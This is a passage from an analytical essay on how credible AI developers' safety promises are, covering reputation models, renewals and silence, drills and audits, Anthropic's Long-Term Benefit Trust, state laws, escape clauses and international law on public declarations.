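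Suppose the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.5 for exploiting a partner, and 40 per cent of people are honest. A self-interested person who cooperates with a defector suffers a loss between 0 and 1, the size of which only he knows. Li and Lukyanov's formulas then imply that about 41 per cent of self-interested young people cooperate with an unmarked partner. None would if the marks always disappeared before the next meeting, or even if only one in six did.

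When the temptation is larger, the outcome can depend on expectations. If the payoff from exploiting a partner is 3 and 60 per cent of people are honest, there are two equilibria: one in which all the self-interested young cooperate with unmarked partners, and one in which none do. The tipping point between them is 24 per cent cooperation, and cooperation collapses when people expect less than that from others like themselves.

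A single mark doesn't record why someone failed to cooperate. This doesn't matter in the model, where all defection is deliberate. A regulator that gave developers the same mark for forgetting a promise as for deliberately breaking it would give them a reason to pay attention, but it would learn less about whether their managers could be trusted to keep a promise they knew was due.

### What a renewal tells recipients

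A renewal is a later act or statement by which the promisor reaffirms an assurance. In the earlier example of unseen replacement, thirty years without news reduced recipients' belief that the people in charge would keep the assurance from 0.9 to 0.43. If a renewal is $L$ times as likely to come from managers who mean it as from managers who don't, it changes a belief of $p$ to

$$p'=\frac{Lp}{Lp+1-p}$$

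With $L=3$, the belief rises from 0.43 to 0.69. If a renewal requires nothing of the managers, those who mean it may be only 1.1 times as likely to issue it as those who don't, which would raise the belief to just 0.45.

$L$ is large when managers who don't mean to keep the promise would find renewing it awkward or expensive. Republishing an old web page is neither awkward nor expensive. If a new chief executive says publicly exactly what result would make her halt training, and who would have to carry out the halt, critics can quote her statement against her later. She could still be insincere, but an insincere executive has more reason than a sincere one to avoid being so specific.

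Apart from what it reveals, a renewal can improve the company's chance of noticing the trigger, because somebody has to read the promise to reaffirm it. In the earlier chain, credibility falls to about 0.24 when willingness is 0.43 instead of 0.8. Suppose a costless renewal raises willingness only to 0.45, but preparing it leads the company to appoint someone to watch for the trigger, which raises the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.95. Credibility then rises to about 0.35, and nearly all of the gain comes from the higher chance of noticing.

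This gives a rough idea of how often to renew. If each renewal fully restored attention, which then fell by 7 per cent a year, annual renewals would keep the average chance of noticing at 97 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for renewals every five years and 72 per cent for renewals every ten. A renewal would not restore any attention if the press office issued it without consulting anyone who runs the tests.

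### When silence is evidence

How much recipients should infer from silence depends on who would have spoken. The table shows how a belief of 0.43 should change after one year with or without a statement.

| Kind of statement | Made by managers who mean it | Made by managers who don't | Belief if they make it | Belief if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional reaffirmation | 30% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.37 |
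| Customary yearly reaffirmation | 99% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| Reassurance when in trouble | 40% | 60% | 0.33 | 0.53 |

When managers reaffirm a promise only occasionally, a year of silence is weak evidence that they have abandoned it, since most managers who mean to keep it would have been silent too. If no one would have spoken either way, the silence is no evidence at all. When a yearly statement is customary, repeating it adds very little confidence, but omitting it sharply reduces confidence, because hardly anyone who still meant the promise would have dropped the statement. A routine annual sentence in a company report can therefore be worth having because outsiders would learn something important if it disappeared.

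Recipients need to ask why the assurance disappeared. If a company has shortened its whole annual report, or its lawyers have told it to stop making any public statements, managers who mean to keep the promise will also have stopped repeating it, and the 99 per cent figure no longer applies. The inference is strongest when the company keeps repeating its other assurances and omits only this one.

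Silence can also be reassuring. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, a firm's reputation rises while customers see no breakdowns, but drifts down while they wait for a success they would expect from a good firm. If journalists would probably have learned of a missed trigger, the lack of stories about one is mild evidence that the developer hasn't missed any. When the trigger is rare, this is weaker evidence that the developer is paying attention, because an inattentive developer would usually have had nothing to miss.

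A long silence may also change how the promisor behaves. In *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022), as a firm goes longer without a public breakthrough, it loses revenue, its investment first rises and then falls, and it eventually leaves the market. A developer that has received no credit for its safety work in years may similarly be close to giving up on it.

### Whether frequent reassurance breeds doubt

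In the last row of the table, managers who don't mean to keep the promise are more likely to repeat it, so hearing from them lowers belief in the promise from 0.43 to 0.33. In this case, repeating a promise is a sign of second thoughts, as people sometimes say. Silence should therefore raise belief, here to 0.53. A well-informed recipient can't consistently treat both reassurance and silence as bad signs, because their belief must on average stay where it was.

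Frequency alone doesn't produce the effect. The yearly statement in the second row is far more frequent than the others and does no harm, because it comes on a fixed date whatever is happening. A reassurance is suspicious when it is unscheduled and follows a resignation or a leak. Even then, a developer with nothing to hide would want to respond to a recent accusation, so the 40 and 60 per cent could easily be the other way round.

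In a model that Mailath and Samuelson describe, following Ely and Välimäki, trying to look trustworthy destroys trust, but this depends on the promisor doing something harmful for the sake of appearances. A doctor knows whether each patient needs a major operation or a minor treatment. Most doctors want what is best for the patient, but a few always operate. Patients see only what the doctor did to earlier patients. A good doctor whose last several patients all needed operations starts to look like one of the bad ones, and might give the next patient who needs an operation the minor treatment to prove otherwise. Patients foresee this and stay away. The good doctor then has reason to start proving himself earlier, and the same reasoning carries back until no patient ever visits a doctor who puts enough weight on the future.

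If an outside evaluator of AI models feared a reputation for approving everything, it might fail a safe model to show its independence, and developers who expected this would avoid the evaluator. Repeating a sentence in an annual report doesn't displace any useful decision, so this argument gives no reason to worry about it.

### Drills, audits and budgets

The people who issue a statement may have no part in watching for the trigger, so recipients can look at what the company does to find out whether anyone is watching.

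The most direct test of whether a developer is still paying attention is a drill, in which someone feeds a simulated dangerous result into the developer's system and sees whether it reaches a person with the authority to halt training. Suppose an attentive developer passes 95 per cent of the time and an inattentive one 30 per cent. A pass then raises the probability that the developer is attentive from 0.7 to 0.88, and a failure lowers it to 0.14. If we treat that probability as the chance of noticing, credibility in the original example goes from 0.45 to 0.57 after a pass and to 0.09 after a failure. These figures assume the drill is a surprise. With a month's warning, an inattentive developer could appoint someone just for the drill, so a pass would be much weaker evidence of attention.

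An audit can check things that a drill misses, such as whether the promise is still in force and whether the staff responsible for it can see the relevant test results. Its findings can be useful without being very detailed. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Ekmekci in which a ratings agency sees noisy evidence of a firm's effort and publishes only its current rating. Customers rely on the firm when the rating is high and stay away for a while when it is low. If the firm might be a commitment type, there is an equilibrium in which a patient firm earns nearly as much as it would by binding itself, however long the relationship has lasted. Customers never see enough to decide for good what kind of firm it is, so its reputation doesn't fade as it would if they saw everything. But this assumes that the agency keeps watching, and an auditor's attention can lapse too.

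A budget line shows whether the developer is still paying people to attend to the assurance between drills and audits. Recipients can compare it from year to year and notice a cut as they would notice a missing annual statement. The budget line can mislead them if the money pays for staff who have no access to the training runs.

All three are better evidence that the promisor is paying attention than that it is willing to keep its promise. A developer could make a drill more demanding by pausing a real training run for a day, which would show that it can stop a run but not that its managers would abandon the model for good.

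## Arrangements that hold without the promisor's goodwill

A recipient who doubts that the developer's managers would stop as promised can ask for a binding arrangement that depends less on their willingness. The developer might put money at risk, give someone else the decision, or accept a law that punishes a breach. How well such an arrangement protects the recipient depends on who can undo it, what they would lose by undoing it, and whether it still works after the developer has forgotten the promise.

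### Costs paid in advance and costs paid on breach

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon compared two ways for leaders to show that they mean what they say. They can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment, which voters would punish them for only if they abandoned it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

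Ignoring discounting, consider the developer that gains 10 from outsiders' trust and later loses 6 by stopping training. Suppose it first spends 3 on a safety institute to show that it is serious. When the trigger comes, it can't recover the 3 whether it stops or continues, and it still loses 6 by stopping and nothing by continuing.

Here, higher spending suggests that the developer means to continue. A developer that means to stop gains 4 overall from being trusted, so it would spend up to 4 to win that trust. One that means to continue gains 10, so it could spend more. Fearon's leaders are different, because those who would fight for a territory are also those who value it most. Money spent in advance is better evidence that a developer will stop if it buys something mainly useful to a company that will stop, such as a tested procedure for halting a large training run.

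A penalty of 7 for breaking the promise changes the later choice, since continuing now loses 7 and stopping loses 6. If only half of breaches are discovered, the penalty has to be above 12. A penalty can also improve attention, which reputation alone does little to encourage when keeping the promise would mean a large loss. If the penalty covers accidental breaches too, missing the trigger brings the same penalty as ignoring it, so managers have a reason to pay someone to watch for it, but only as long as they remember that the penalty exists.

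### Pledged assets

A promisor can also hand over something of value that it will forfeit if it breaks its word. The economist Oliver Williamson called such pledges hostages in a 1983 article on how they support trade. A supplier may refuse to build specialised equipment for a buyer who could cancel the order, because nobody else would want the equipment. If the buyer puts up something it would lose by cancelling, the supplier can safely build the equipment and charge less.

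The holder of a hostage may be tempted to keep it even when the promisor has honored the promise. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and should offer the uglier one, because the other side will be less eager to find an excuse not to return her. The best hostage is therefore something the promisor values highly and the holder doesn't value at all. But a holder who gains nothing from a breach has little reason to look for one, which matters if the promisor has stopped checking too. An AI developer could address this by leaving money with a neutral trustee and paying a separate evaluator to watch for breaches.

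The bigger obstacle is how large the pledge would have to be. Anthropic expected its stock market listing to value it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, an October 2026 Reuters report in The Standard. If stopping a training run cost the company a twentieth of that, the pledge would have to exceed $75 billion to outweigh the loss. The company's record-breaking share sale the following month raised $81 billion, according to an Associated Press story carried by the television station WPXI.

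### Automatic execution and independent bodies

The programs in Tennenholtz's game could hold farmers to their word because nobody could reconsider once the programs were running. A data centre could similarly require a fresh code from an outside evaluator every month and halt large training runs without one. If everybody forgot the promise, the codes would stop arriving and the training would halt. If the evaluator instead had to send an order to stop, the same forgetfulness would let training continue. An automatic device can therefore make inattention work in the recipient's favour, provided that halting is the default.

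An engineer who maintains the system could probably disable it, though, and the company could move its training to another data centre. False alarms are also a danger, because if the system halts harmless runs every few weeks, staff will get used to overriding it and may override a justified halt too.

Governments more often delegate decisions to people than to machines. In a 1985 paper, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker would resist the temptation to inflate that Kydland and Prescott had described. Members of an independent body can also remember a promise that everyone at an AI company has forgotten. But the body needs access to the relevant facts, its members change, and whoever created it can often abolish it.

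### England after 1688

A state that makes a promise may also control the courts and the law. English kings had this problem with their lenders. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt, and the bankers he owed could do little about it.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 made the Crown's promises to repay its lenders credible. The Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament, and it later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament also represented wealthy people who would suffer if the government cheated its creditors. North and Weingast's main evidence is how much the government could then borrow. Its debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on its long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the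 1730s.

But lenders were still charging 14 per cent about five years after the revolution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh, in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after it, partly because of war and political instability. British rates also moved together with Dutch ones, which English constitutional reform can hardly explain, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run.

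David Stasavage objects in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that Parliament could have defaulted just as the king had. Many government creditors belonged to the Whig party, while the rival Tories drew much of their support from landowners, who paid taxes to service the debt. On his account, the government's credit depended on the Whigs holding power and became secure only once they dominated Parliament after 1715.

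The growth in debt still supports North and Weingast's argument, since lenders don't lend seventeen times as much to a government they expect to default. But war explains why the government wanted to borrow so much, and the interest rates suggest that lenders took a long time to feel safe. Stasavage's point seems the most useful for judging other institutions. Parliament could undo the promise to repay, but for long periods the people who dominated it would have been hurt by a default.

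### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has gone further than a published promise by giving an outside body power over its board. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, describe a trust of five people who use a special class of shares to choose directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their own successors after consulting the company. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs joined in October 2026. Outsiders know who the trustees are, so they can reassess the trust when its membership changes.

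According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. La Nacion's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that this majority is narrow. The trust elects three of the seven directors directly. Other shareholders elect another three, and the co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The Standard reports that Anthropic has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee.

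The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they objected to a training run, they would have to work through the directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nacion that the trustees might be unable to remove a majority of the board.

Trustees can be inattentive too. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October 2026. The chief executive could break ties at that time, and so would have decided the matter if the six sitting directors had split evenly over a dangerous model. The trustees can ask for information, but Morley and his colleagues note that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets. Whether the trustees learn of a trigger therefore depends partly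 on what they think to ask.

It was long unclear how others could override Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023 the trust's lawyers disclosed that a supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported in November 2026 that dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights.

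Requiring all seven founders to agree to dissolve the trust is probably a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because they are unlikely to decide independently. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed united since, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recounts. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing in some crisis, the chance that all seven would agree would be only 21 per cent, but if they act as one, it would be 80 per cent.

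Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for more tests. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also concludes that together they can overrule the trust. NPR puts each founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the combined equity of the 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. In Stasavage's account of England, the promise to lenders became safe once lenders had a strong hold on the body that could break it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the people who could remove the trust are among those who would lose the most money if it stopped a valuable model.

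The founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which weakens this temptation. A founder with $20 billion who keeps that promise has $4 billion left, so if the share price halved, he would personally lose $2 billion instead of $10 billion. Some founders may also care more about the company's purpose than about either sum. Employees chose a company known for caution, but those hired after the listing may not feel the same.

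The trust should matter more as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough of them have gone, although he thinks it looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The Standard adds that when most founders have left and their special voting share has disappeared, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms. An outsider would then normally need two yearly elections to replace a majority. This timing suits a long-term assurance because the trust gets stronger as the people who gave the assurance leave. But the trust is weakest now, while the founders can still combine with employees to remove it.

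Even a secure trust would not make any particular promise binding. The trustees serve the general purpose of combining profit with the long-term benefit of humanity, and they could honestly decide that breaking an old promise served that purpose. The trust already existed when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The public also cannot take the trustees to court. According to Morley and his colleagues, the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement.

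Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This makes it easier for them to defend keeping a promise that loses money. Gadinis compares this with Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's high offer, whatever they thought of him as an owner. But Anthropic's directors decide how to balance the two interests, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue them over it.

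Little is yet known about how the trust would behave under pressure. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders helped them hold back the Mythos model for several months in 2026, when they felt they were ahead of their rivals. A delay that the founders support and that carries little competitive risk doesn't show whether the trustees could impose one against the founders' wishes.

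### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him, the news agency ANI reported. Amodei wants the evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to WPXI. Anthropic invited researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, to examine internal data and interview staff. Using this access, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

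Evaluators make it harder for managers to continue training unnoticed, but no harder to continue it. They could also catch a trigger that the company's own staff had missed. The company can still end the arrangement whenever it likes, but outsiders would see the evaluators leave and could draw their own conclusions, as long as the evaluators were free to talk about it. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year may be reluctant to talk.

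Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). A signatory that abandoned the accord would risk displeasing the administration, which could be expensive for a company that sells to the government. That deterrent could weaken if a new president took office or the current one lost interest.

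### State laws

California has turned some of the developers' promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers, so they can raise a missed trigger even if their managers haven't noticed it or would rather ignore it.

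The developer can't repeal this law, but it can rewrite its framework. The law specifies which subjects a framework must cover and leaves the thresholds to the company. The developer must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. This makes it riskier for the developer to break a promise secretly than to withdraw it openly, so the law gives less protection to recipients who would also be harmed by an open withdrawal.

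The fine is also tiny compared with what stopping could cost. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Several violations, a lawsuit by the state's attorney general and press attention would together hurt much more than one fine, but they are unlikely to outweigh the value of a leading model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office to oversee developers, so someone outside the company will be responsible for keeping track of what it said. New York's legislature can repeal the law, and Congress could override it, but either would take a public vote, which is much harder than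 changing a commitment on a company's web page.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Developers often say that they would slow down if their competitors did. On Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will do the rest of what Amodei calls pacing only if the whole industry does. Such a condition is sound because a developer loses less by stopping when its rivals stop too. Suppose a developer that stops alone loses 6 units, 5 of them in business that goes to its rivals. If everyone stops, it loses only 1, so it will keep its word in many more circumstances.

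A conditional promise can be very credible and still never require the promisor to act. Suppose a developer promises to stop if all five of its rivals stop, and each rival independently has an 80 per cent chance of stopping. The chance that all five stop is only 33 per cent. If the promise required only four to stop, the chance of meeting the condition would be 74 per cent, but the developer would sometimes lose business to the rival that carried on.

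When rival developers have each promised to stop if the others do, they can all keep their word either by stopping or by continuing while each waits for the others. To stop, one of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a time to stop together. They also need a way to check on one another, because a developer that would rather continue can always claim to suspect that a competitor hasn't stopped.

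In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds, levels of ability at which developers would have to respond. They would make it easier to tell when a rival had to act on its promise, since a company couldn't avoid acting by defining danger differently from everyone else. They wouldn't settle what happens if a company measures its models carelessly or if a developer outside the group ignores the thresholds.

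Amodei's proposal at the end of that month, announced along with a delay to Anthropic's own next model, relies on law. WPXI quotes his call for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. He also wants mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Such a law would meet the condition in the developers' promises by binding all of them at once, at least within one country. A company's managers could then stop without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them, and a regulator could act if they did not. But the law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei says are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones.

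### The price of a way out

A promise that nobody can undo may turn out to be a mistake even if its test is still current. A halt could leave a more reckless developer in the lead, or block a model needed to fix a flaw in one already in use. Morley and his colleagues called Anthropic's trust "a kind of modest experiment", and gave stockholders a way to override it partly because nobody had tried such an arrangement.

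Rigidity can also keep a developer from making a promise at all. Suppose that when the trigger comes, the developer has a 90% chance of losing 6 by stopping and a 10% chance of losing 60, perhaps because the test has become obsolete. Under a promise with no exceptions, it would lose 11.4 on average. If outsiders' trust is worth 10 to the developer, it will refuse to bind itself.

With an escape clause that lets the developer continue if it pays 15, the developer will stop when stopping costs 6 and pay when stopping would cost 60, so the promise costs it 6.9 on average. Outsiders can expect it to stop nine times in ten. If their trust is therefore worth 9 to the developer instead of 10, the developer still gains 2.1 on balance and will make the promise. It would always pay rather than stop if the escape payment were below 6, and would again refuse to promise anything if the payment were above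 36.

Susanne Lohmann applied similar reasoning to central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). In her model, the government can overrule an independent central banker but loses something by doing so. The banker follows her own judgement in ordinary times and, in a severe shock, gives the government enough of what it wants to avoid being overruled. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner made a related argument about trade agreements in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments under sudden pressure from a struggling industry can use an escape clause, accept a penalty, and then return to the agreement. Without the clause, they might abandon the agreement or never have signed it.

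By this standard, many AI assurances have escape clauses that are too easy to invoke. The companies that made commitments at Seoul need only explain their changes, and California adds little more than a deadline for the explanation. Who decides whether an exception applies matters as much as how easy it is to invoke. A developer that can declare its own test obsolete will be most inclined to do so when the test has just blocked its best model.

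A notice period might work better than a payment. The developer could withdraw its promise at any time, but would have to wait six months after announcing the withdrawal before training past the old threshold. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so waiting would set back a company in a close race, and no recipient would profit from accusing it falsely. Governments and rivals would have half a year to prepare. The developer would still have to recognize that its plans conflicted with the promise, and someone outside the company would have to check that it waited.

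## How to read the words of an assurance and the silence after them

Before a developer can recognise that its plans conflict with a promise, its managers have to know what the promise requires. Outsiders who want to hold the developer to it need to know too, and the two sides may read the same words differently. Suppose a developer published this sentence years ago and has not mentioned it since:

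*We will not train any model above danger level 3 until our safeguards are adequate.*

### Seven questions to put to the text

It looks firm, but a regulator who tried to apply it today would have to settle a good deal first.

| Question | What the sentence leaves open |
|---|---|
| Who promises? | "We" may or may not include a subsidiary, or a partner that trains models with the developer's code. |
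| To whom? | It names nobody, so it is unclear who could complain or agree to a change. |
| What exactly? | "Train" may or may not cover adapting a finished model or merging two models into one. |
| On what trigger? | The level depends on a test that the developer might replace. |
| Who judges that the trigger has occurred? | Presumably the developer, which would also judge whether its safeguards are adequate. |
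| For how long? | There is no end date, though the ban lifts once the safeguards are adequate. |
| Who may change it? | The developer neither reserves a right to change it nor gives one up. |

The sentence is also flawed in practice, because the developer can't measure a model's level until it has at least partly trained the model. By then the model may already be above level 3. A sensible reader would take the sentence to mean that training must stop as soon as a test shows a level above 3, but that reading goes beyond the words.

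Who judges probably matters most. If a developer decides both when the trigger has occurred and when its safeguards are good enough, it has promised little more than to do what it thinks best. The promise still requires the developer to judge honestly, and internal messages might later show that it didn't.

### "Will", "commit to", "intend to" and "aim to"

A developer's obligations depend on the verb it uses. *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) compares predictions, statements of intention and promises. In its example, a friend is hiring a coach to take people to a demonstration on Saturday. Someone who tells her that he will probably come, or that he has decided to come, owes her honesty, reasonable grounds for what he says, and a warning if he turns out not to be coming. Only a promise obliges him to turn up, and a timely warning is then not enough.

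If the developer had written "we intend not to train", it would have to be sincere, have reasonable grounds for saying so, and warn outsiders before changing its plans. Once it had warned them, it could train. "We aim not to train" is even weaker because it describes a goal, and a developer that made a real effort and failed would not have broken its word. "We commit to not training" is a promise on almost any reading.

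"We will not train" is the hardest to classify, since people use "will" for all three. Owens notes that "I will take you home" can commit the speaker in the right situation, so a reader has to look at the setting. The sentence is much closer to a promise if the developer gave it to a regulator deciding whether to propose a new law than if an executive said it in passing in an interview.

Owens argues that people make a promise only by communicating that they mean to take on the obligation, so they can avoid it by adding "but I'm not promising". Companies have their own versions of this phrase, such as "this describes our current policy". A company might say "will" to a regulator and put the disclaimer at the foot of a web page. Owens rejects the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah's view that anyone who behaves as if they mean to bind themselves has done so. Owens's counterexample is a man who goes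 through a wedding believing that it is only a rehearsal and that the bride, an old girlfriend, is standing in for the woman he will marry the next day. The objection is fair, but a company can hardly claim similar confusion about a text its lawyers have approved.

### What the law says when a state promises in public

International law has the most developed rules on public promises that need no one's acceptance to be binding. Those rules bind states, not companies, so they offer only an analogy for an AI developer's assurance.

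In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to appear, but its officials made statements outside the court during 1974. In June the president's office announced that France would be "in a position" to move to underground tests after that summer's series. France also told New Zealand in a note that these would be its last atmospheric tests "in the normal course of events". In July the president told a press conference that they would be the last. In August the defence minister said that the government had done its best to ensure this. In October he said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and when someone pointed out that he had omitted "in the normal course of events", he agreed.

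The International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that France had bound itself, although Australia's attorney-general thought that the French foreign minister's version, given to the United Nations in September, fell "far short of an undertaking". A state that makes a public declaration intending to be bound by it must keep it, even if it gets nothing in return and no other state accepts or replies. The judges took the French statements as a whole, so the later, unqualified statements overrode the qualification made in June. They also held that France had not reserved an "arbitrary power of reconsideration".

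Australia thus received a promise it had said it didn't have, but lost its case because the judges decided that there was nothing left to rule on. *Word Made Law*, a comment on the judgments, argues that the nuclear powers might well have ignored an unfavourable decision and that the court chose to avoid the question of whether the tests were illegal. If so, the judges had their own reason to find a promise in fairly loose words, and other recipients of assurances shouldn't count on such a generous reading.

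The International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body of legal experts, drew on the judgments to write ten Guiding Principles on such declarations. A declaration creates obligations only if its terms are clear and specific. If the scope of those obligations is in doubt, the reader should interpret them narrowly, giving most weight to the text and then considering the context and circumstances.

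Other states' reactions also matter. In 1995 the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements about their nuclear weapons to states that had none, and those states doubted that the statements were binding. The Commission thought the wording justified their doubts.

Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can bind a state by virtue of their office, while other officials can do so only within their field. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent a note about Venezuela's sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note was later held void in Colombian law because he lacked the authority to make such a commitment, but Colombia has not challenged it internationally. By analogy, a developer's chief executive can bind the company in the eyes of outsiders even if the board never approved the promise, but a researcher posting on social media probably can't.

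A state also may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. The Commission lists three considerations: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Suppose the developer deletes its sentence a week before starting work on a level 4 model. It had reserved no right to withdraw, a government had put off a licensing law because of the promise, and nothing has changed except that a rival has released a better model. By these standards the withdrawal looks arbitrary. It would look much less so if the developer had reserved the right to withdraw at six months' notice and had given that notice.

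### Good faith, changed circumstances and disuse

The main rules for interpreting treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 31 requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Good faith excludes contrived readings. A developer that relabelled level 4 as level 3 just before a training run would keep its assurance only under such a reading.

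An old assurance also raises the question of whether the meaning of its words changes over time. The International Law Commission (2018) considers how the parties' later practice can help show whether they meant a term to evolve. "Adequate" safeguards naturally means safeguards adequate against whatever dangers exist at the time, whereas "danger level 3" would have a fixed meaning if the developer had defined it in a dated annex.

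Under Article 62, a state can escape a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. The state can't rely on a change caused by its own breach. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had pointed to the end of communism, the project's falling economic value and new knowledge about its environmental effects, but the court found that even together these were not enough.

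By that standard, a developer could not excuse itself by saying that its rivals were catching up, because anyone making such a promise would have expected rivals. It would have a better case if researchers had discovered that the level 3 test measured nothing dangerous.

When the International Law Commission drafted the Vienna Convention in the 1960s, it explained that long disuse can end a treaty only if the parties' conduct shows that they have in effect agreed to abandon it. Australia sued France under a 1928 agreement that France claimed had fallen into disuse. France still formally denounced the agreement in January 1974, and the judges never decided whether its claim was right.

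The recipient's silence usually matters more here than the promisor's. In 1908 Thailand, then called Siam, received a map that put the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side of the border. It didn't object for decades, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice held that it had accepted the line. Such silence is called acquiescence, and it counts against a party only when the situation called for a response. If the developer openly trains a level 4 model and a regulator who knows about it says nothing for five years, the developer can fairly claim that the regulator accepted the training. If no model has ever passed level 3, the regulator has had nothing to object to, and twenty years of silence on both sides leave the promise unchanged.

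Silence can also add to a party's obligations. The International Law Commission notes that conduct, and in some situations even silence, may bind a state if others can reasonably rely on it. If a regulator publishes its reading of the developer's sentence, tells the developer that it is relying on that reading, and gets no correction, the developer will find it harder to insist on a narrower reading later.

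### Promissory estoppel

Private law's nearest equivalent is promissory estoppel, which protects people who relied on a promise but gave nothing in return for it. In the United States, a court can enforce such a promise if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. The court may award less than the full value of the promise. Suppose a developer promises an evaluation firm five years of access to its models, and the firm spends $2 million on new staff, hoping to make a $5 million profit. If the developer then immediately withdraws the promise, a court might award the firm the $2 million it spent but nothing for the lost profit.

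English law is narrower. A landlord who agreed to accept a lower rent during a war may be unable to claim the difference afterwards, but a tenant generally can't sue on the promise alone.

Most people who read a safety pledge could not use either version, because they did not rely on it in a way that a court could value in money. A government that delayed a law relied on the pledge, but it could have legislated whenever it liked. A rival that slowed its training might show a large loss, but a judge could well ask whether it was reasonable to rely on a competitor's web page. A developer that reserves the right to change its policies makes everyone's reliance less reasonable.

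### Expectation or authority

Someone with no legal claim may still have a moral one, and philosophers disagree about its basis. Scanlon bases it on the expectation that the promisor created. Under what he calls Principle F, the promisor has a duty to perform unless released, but only if the promisor knows that the recipient wants to be sure of performance and both understand what is going on. The recipient need not have acted on the promise or lost anything.

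Owens agrees with Hart that a promise gives the recipient authority over what the promisor does, and adds that people want this authority for its own sake. If recipients only wanted to know what would happen, he argues, a prediction would often serve them just as well. Suppose you would enjoy a party only if a certain acquaintance stayed away. He tells you that he would love to go, but his doctor says he will be in bed for the next 48 hours. That is better evidence that he will stay away than any statement of his intentions, but if the doctor is wrong, your acquaintance is still free to go.

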